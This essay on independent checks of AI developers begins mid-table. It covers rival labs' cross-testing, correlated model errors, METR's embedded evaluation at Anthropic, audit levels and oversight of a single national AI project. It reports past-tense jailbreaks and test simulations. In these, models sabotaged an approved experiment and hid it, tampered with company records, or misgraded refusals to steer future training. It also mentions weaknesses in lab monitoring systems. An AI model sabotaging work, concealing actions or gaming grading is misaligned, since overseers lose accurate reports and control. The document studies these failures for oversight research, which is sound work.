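| Avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts | Refused as many as 70 percent of questions, and were often wrong when they answered |
| Avoiding scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse, especially with its reasoning switched on |

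The Claude models' most specific weakness was to harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Opus 4 would list tactics for promoting racism if the user asked what had worked "in the past". OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted that request, but the same phrasing worked on o4-mini when a user asked how restaurant owners used to fool health inspectors.

OpenAI's staff also found that their automated grader had made many mistakes, more of them about Claude than about their own models. They concluded that these mistakes explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on one jailbreak test. A rival can misjudge a model it doesn't know well, though in this case OpenAI caught the mistakes itself.

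Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. But The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own models.

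It is hard to identify a serious fault that either company learned about only from the other. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. The public already knew about GPT-4o's sycophancy. An April 2025 update had made the model validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and discussed the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic did test some situations that OpenAI's own tests had neglected, including whistleblowing.

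The exercise also produced no clear case of a company acting on the other's findings. OpenAI said its next model, GPT-5, was much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. But it credited the improvement to its own training methods, and it had released GPT-5 in early August, before the two reports came out.

### Wider tests in 2026

The two companies do not appear to have announced a second exchange, but researchers linked to Anthropic have since tested a wider range of models without needing the other developers to take part. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested released models in simulated jobs. The models came from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies. One of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

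In one simulation, the model acts as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros so the training seemed to succeed but did nothing, and it admitted this only when questioned directly. Of the 11 other models, only Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so only once.

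In another simulation, a startup founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

These numbers don't reliably show which company's models are safest. The researchers developed each simulation by trial and error on a few models, so a low score may only mean that they hadn't found a situation in which that model would misbehave. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. A company that designs the tests could make a competitor look bad without reporting anything false.

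Anthropic's researchers asked several models, including their own, to grade transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, and to say whether it had complied. The right answer was always no, but the researchers told the graders that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 14 percent for four models from other developers. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent.

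A company that used its own models to grade one another could therefore miss a bias that a competitor's model would expose. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude tends to defend, so other model families may have similar biases on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance also removed most of Claude's errors, though some models then often refused to answer.

### Methods and people that cross over

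A company can help expose faults in a rival's model without having access to it, by publishing a tool for finding them. The 2026 simulations ran on Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays out a situation with the model under test. Any developer can use Petri on its own models, including ones that outsiders have never seen. But the developer is then checking itself and can keep the results private.

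People who change employers also bring knowledge of what went wrong at the last one. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements may stop such people from describing an old employer's mistakes, but they can still look for the same mistakes in their new employer's models. They also bring their old habits, which could make AI companies more alike. Some observers have the same fear about the nuclear weapons laboratories.

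### Two discoveries of weak cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government and said the public faced no immediate threat. Nobody has said which standards are affected or whether the attacks break or only weaken them (CyberScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

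The two companies had found flaws in a technology they both depend on and were not checking each other's models. The case still helps show what a second discovery adds to the first.

A finding is more believable when a competitor discovers it too, especially if outsiders can't check it themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the system, while the AES result was much harder to verify. A second discovery would therefore have added little to the credibility of the HAWK result and more to that of the AES result. The December findings are secret, so outsiders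 have nothing to run, and the agreement between two competitors is some of the best evidence they have.

A second discovery also suggests that other people will find the same thing. One company might have been lucky or unusually skilled, but when two succeed within months, a third may soon follow. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy then offers only brief protection, and replacing the weak cryptography becomes more urgent. The leaders of a single AI project would have known only about their own discovery, and might have overestimated how long they could keep it secret.

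With enough findings, two searchers can even estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one company finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / c

Suppose one company finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). They have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. If both companies tend to find the same easy flaws, the number in common will be too high for this estimate, and more than five will remain.

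Outsiders can't do this calculation for the December findings because the companies haven't said how many weaknesses each found or whether any were the same. The companies are also withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't rule out that a rumor of one discovery prompted the other search.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Rival companies increasingly use AI models to test other AI models, so it matters whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and how 349 models answered about 12,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first set, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, they did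 so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, since a tempting wrong answer will attract people as well as models. It is more worrying that the company made little difference. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with pairs of more accurate models making more similar errors.

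Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend by a different method. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The simplest version of the measure counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of questions. If they agree on 91 percent, halfway from 82 to 100, κ is 0.5. For equally accurate models, this κ equals the correlation r in the formula for shared misses. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

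Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands were more alike. The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of others, and all nine favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's.

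Later studies mostly agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. I think 0.77 exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said "50 percent" every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

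*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is more useful here because it compares a second model with a second try by the same model. On questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, two answers from one small model had errors that correlated at 0.91. For two different models the figure was 0.59. The number of independent models that *n* such models are worth is:

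n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.59, 30 different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total to two.

Nobody has shown that misses in safety testing are correlated to the same degree. If they were, and a checker missed 10 percent of faults, adding a second copy of the same model would still leave about 9.2 percent undetected. Adding a different model instead would leave 6.3 percent, and adding a fully independent one would leave 1 percent. A rival's model would be well short of independent but much better than using the same model twice, which a single AI project might have to do if it had only one leading model.

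Choosing a checker from another company may not be enough, though. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The greatest benefit came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that gave one readily, although the experiment was small.

A majority vote among rival models can also discard a correct answer that only one of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a safety team would do better to investigate when a single model disagrees than to accept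 the majority's answer.

Models from different companies seem to differ more in their values than in their factual mistakes. Anthropic describes a study that gave models from four companies more than 300,000 situations where two principles conflict, such as earning a company profit and treating its customers fairly.

The models often responded very differently, including some from the same company. That fits the grading experiment, in which Claude models shared a bias that their competitors mostly lacked. A rival may therefore be better at noticing a model's odd priorities than at catching a factual error that every model makes.

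### Why the mistakes are alike

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can absorb the same misconceptions. Most also use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and then train the model to give answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes some of the similarity between models to this last step. Goel and colleagues also found a stronger trend toward similarity among models trained to follow instructions, and early signs that changing the architecture would not help much.

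Some developers train models on the outputs of other companies' models. This practice, called distillation, can pass on the original model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies judge their models with the same tests, so they may all leave the same faults in place.

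Some of the apparent similarity in models' errors may come from mistakes in the tests. Test writers sometimes mark the wrong answer as correct, and good models will then agree on the right answer, which is counted as a shared error. As models improve, these questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Nobody has separated the causes of the similarity well enough to say how much each contributes.

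All these studies also measure the mistakes of models, not the mistakes of the people who check them. Engineers at two companies might notice quite different faults in the same model, but that difference will matter less as the companies hand more of the checking to AI.

### Unreleased models, shared faults and antitrust law

AI companies still rarely see their rivals' unreleased models. The 2025 and 2026 tests used released models. The cryptography discoveries involved unreleased models, but each company was testing its own.

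A company may keep quiet about a rival's fault because its own models share it. This leaves no record, so it is hard to know how often it happens. Anthropic has publicly reported grading bias in its own models, which shows that companies don't always keep quiet. But if models' mistakes keep growing more alike, companies will share more of the faults they find in rivals' models and would have to admit to those faults too.

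Companies that agree on how to respond to a danger may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued six days later in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would make chatbot subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

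The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The court may reject their claim, and testing a rival's model and publishing the results looks much safer legally than agreeing on a pace. But if two companies each promised not to release a model until the other had approved it, they might face a similar challenge.

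Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. Without that help, a company that finds a dangerous fault in every leading model, including its own, can publish the finding and stop its own work, but it can't safely agree with its competitors that they will all stop. Employees of several leading laboratories had already acknowledged in July that competition puts intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

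## Appointed checkers at AI companies, and what they would need to replace a rival

Some AI companies now let outside checkers work inside the company, where they can see much more than a rival can. These checkers are AI's closest equivalent to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel or the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but so far they can do this work only when a company invites them.

### METR at Anthropic

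In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The six can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

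The arrangement's strongest point is METR's financial independence. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts access and free use of the models (tokens). In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so Anthropic can't deprive it of funds.

Anthropic chose METR and can end its access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check for this reason, and also because it is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees.

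METR has criticized Anthropic despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. The report had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

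METR, unlike a rival, could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

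METR began most of this work before its six staff moved into the shared office, so it is too early to know whether working there will make them more lenient.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's largest study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks from August 12 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

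The terms of that study were looser than the ones Anthropic announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR could disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

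The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". JASON's plutonium study was similarly hard for outsiders to verify, though METR was able to publish its main finding straight away.

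A single AI project would have no domestic competitors to protect such secrets from. But the government would still have foreign competitors, so it would probably classify the same evidence.

### OpenAI, the White House accord and Illinois

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With a delay of a few months, a finding could appear after OpenAI has replaced the model.

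The four have worked under these agreements for only a few weeks, but an earlier exercise suggests what they might find. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar exercise in March. But because METR works at both companies, any blind spot it has will affect both.

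Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement carries out a voluntary accord with the White House, so a company could abandon it without breaking a law. The auditors have not yet had time to find anything. Because the companies hire them, they start out weak on two of the five points of independence: who picks them and who pays them.

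Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture gives some idea of how appointed checkers may work. In September, the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that has spent heavily to win this kind of work has an obvious reason not to upset its client.

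Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company can't end these audits on its own. But if the federal government ran a single national AI project, the law probably wouldn't cover it, because states can't normally regulate federal operations.

### How deep an audit goes

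Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four levels of assurance. Their costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditors get | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months with one AI system, its variants and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between what the documents describe and what staff do; any deliberate concealment |
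| 2 | Months, with partial access to the workings of key systems, full safety cases and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in parts they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several separate teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

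In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable, level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Three of the co-authors worked at METR and so had an interest in the market they were describing.

METR's autumn study seems to match level 2 in its length and use of interviews, though METR had limited access to unreleased models. Level 3 requires someone other than the company to pay, which is true of METR but not Accenture. Neither has the authority to examine whatever it likes.

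Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who assess one system correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer may have a well-guarded public product and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the tools a model can use or the filters around it. This is a good reason to prefer checkers who stay, like the Board's resident inspectors, to occasional studies like JASON's.

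### Noticing a fault and reproducing it

An appointed checker can be better than a rival at noticing faults before release. No competitor could have spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example. To notice faults reliably, a body would need access that the project can't withdraw and staff who know where to look. The Board has a legal right of access, and METR has recent experience with frontier models, but no existing body has both.

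Reproducing a result is harder. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can show whether it reported them honestly but not whether the result depends on something peculiar to how the company trained its model. To find that out, they would have to train another model, much as Los Alamos used its own nuclear test to cast doubt on Livermore's X-ray laser.

METR's $71 million would cover about a seventh of the most expensive training run of 2025, if the $0.5 billion estimate by Abecassis and colleagues is right. An oversight body could test many claims about training methods on much smaller models, so it would not need to match the project's spending. But it would need its own computing power. METR's autumn study relied on free tokens from Anthropic, which could stop supplying them.

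METR's study also shows that rival developers can be useful as a check without examining each other. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times when it looked only at Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models are. METR could not tell which, but it would not have noticed the discrepancy if it had only one developer's models. A body overseeing a single AI project could not make this comparison unless it had a second set of models.

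### Making the fault public

A checker with inside access learns more than a rival that can only use a company's released models, but it has to negotiate what it may disclose, while the rival can publish whatever it learns. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, each developer approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

An appointed body would need the right to publish its conclusions without prior approval, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret. The Panel's annual reports come close to this. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit, including the secret evidence, to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. In a single AI project, the government would be both owner and regulator, so congressional committees with the right security clearances should also receive the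 full audit. The British committee's request shows why the law would have to require this in advance.

When a checker publishes its recommendations, the response to them also needs to be public. METR has published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for an open model, gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. The Panel's log likewise lists its recommendations with NASA's responses, and a law could require a similar public record for any AI project.

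### Offering another method and another model

Rival developers try different ways of building AI, but reviewers mostly don't. Reviewers can choose different tests, which is why Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors and, at level 4, separate teams that share no dependencies. But a different test can only show that the project's safety method fails, not supply one that works.

To replace a rival, an appointed body would need its own laboratory, with researchers free to pursue an approach the project had rejected. None of the four bodies has had one. Livermore pursued such approaches in nuclear weapons, but it was a second developer, with a design budget and an interest in winning contracts. An appointed body that began to build frontier models would itself become a rival and need its own overseer. A safer laboratory would work on methods and small models, and have no product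 of its own.

If the body had to shut down the project's model, it couldn't supply a replacement. At best, it could require the project to keep the last approved model in working order and reserve enough computing power to run it. An older model would be a poorer substitute than a competitor's latest and might have the same fault, but like NASA's second crew capsule, it would make caution easier.

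### Six things the body would need

| Need | What it is for | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computing power, and staff who can train models | Reproducing results and trying other methods | None of the four bodies; the two weapons laboratories, as rivals |
| Standing access | Noticing faults before release | The Board has the right in law but not fully in practice |
| Money from outside the project | Surviving an unwelcome finding | Congress funds the Board; METR raises its own funds |
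| Seats that fill automatically | Surviving a hostile or inattentive President | JASON elects its own members |
| Publication without clearance | Telling the public and Congress | The Panel's annual report |
| Power to stop work | Making up for the lack of a rival that customers could turn to | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for civilian reactors |

Each of these needs except the first has been at least partly met by some existing body. Of the four bodies, the Board comes closest to meeting them all.

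It would be hard to give a body both automatic seats and the power to stop work. Under the Constitution, the President nominates senior federal officials and the Senate confirms them, so a court might object if a self-selecting group like JASON could halt a government program. Congress could instead let members serve until their successors arrive. It ended that practice for most of the Board's members in 2019. A President could then keep a friendly member in place by nominating nobody, but the body would keep working.

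To use a power to stop work, a body also needs something to measure. White's letter mentions that Dario Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so if the limit were twice the old pace, the project and the body could argue for months over whether the project had exceeded it. If work needed the body's yes vote to proceed, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the project would have to prove it was below the limit.

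### If the best people work for the project

The most serious practical objection is that a single AI project would employ nearly everyone capable of checking it. The pool of qualified people is already small. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in frontier companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They also think most governments struggle to hire and keep people with this expertise. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science of AI safety evaluations and the independence of evaluators.

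One reply is that a checker can be less skilled than the developer and still be useful, if it makes different mistakes. The vulnerabilities that one or two people found in three weeks suggest that the companies' own staff had missed quite a lot.

Brundage and colleagues would also let recent company employees work on narrow parts of an audit, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. A single project could similarly lend engineers to its oversight body for a year or two. But engineers who expected to return would be judging their future bosses, so the body would do better to hire engineers who were leaving the project for good, and match their pay.

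A merger might help the oversight body at first, because the companies' teams would overlap and the body could hire the people the merged project no longer needed. But without a laboratory where its staff kept training models, their knowledge would probably be out of date within a few years.

### If the government is in a hurry

A government that believed it was losing to China might override any oversight body it had created. It could have a respectable reason, because spies could also steal secrets from checkers with deep access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes it lost nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors handle the most sensitive material on monitored devices or at the company's own offices, which would remove most of the security justification for shutting them out.

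They also borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable. The Energy Department's refusals have had little effect on it because its work continues anyway. If an AI project needed the oversight body's consent, an unanswered request would count against approval, and the project would have a reason to cooperate.

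Rules like this make it harder to override the body, but a determined President with a willing Congress could still do it. Rival companies offer only limited protection against this. The government can restrict a company's model, as it did with Fable 5, and can threaten its contracts. But it would have to pressure several organizations with their own money, lawyers and customers, rather than replace a handful of officials.

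The more ambitious reply is to slow the race. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 audits might eventually let the US and China verify that both were following shared safety standards, even if each expected the other to cheat. Officials would then have less reason to override their own checkers, since the adversary would face the same limits. In January they guessed that such audits might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest, and only with large investments soon. A government that merged its AI companies before then would be relying on an oversight body it could still overrule, when it might be most tempted to do so.
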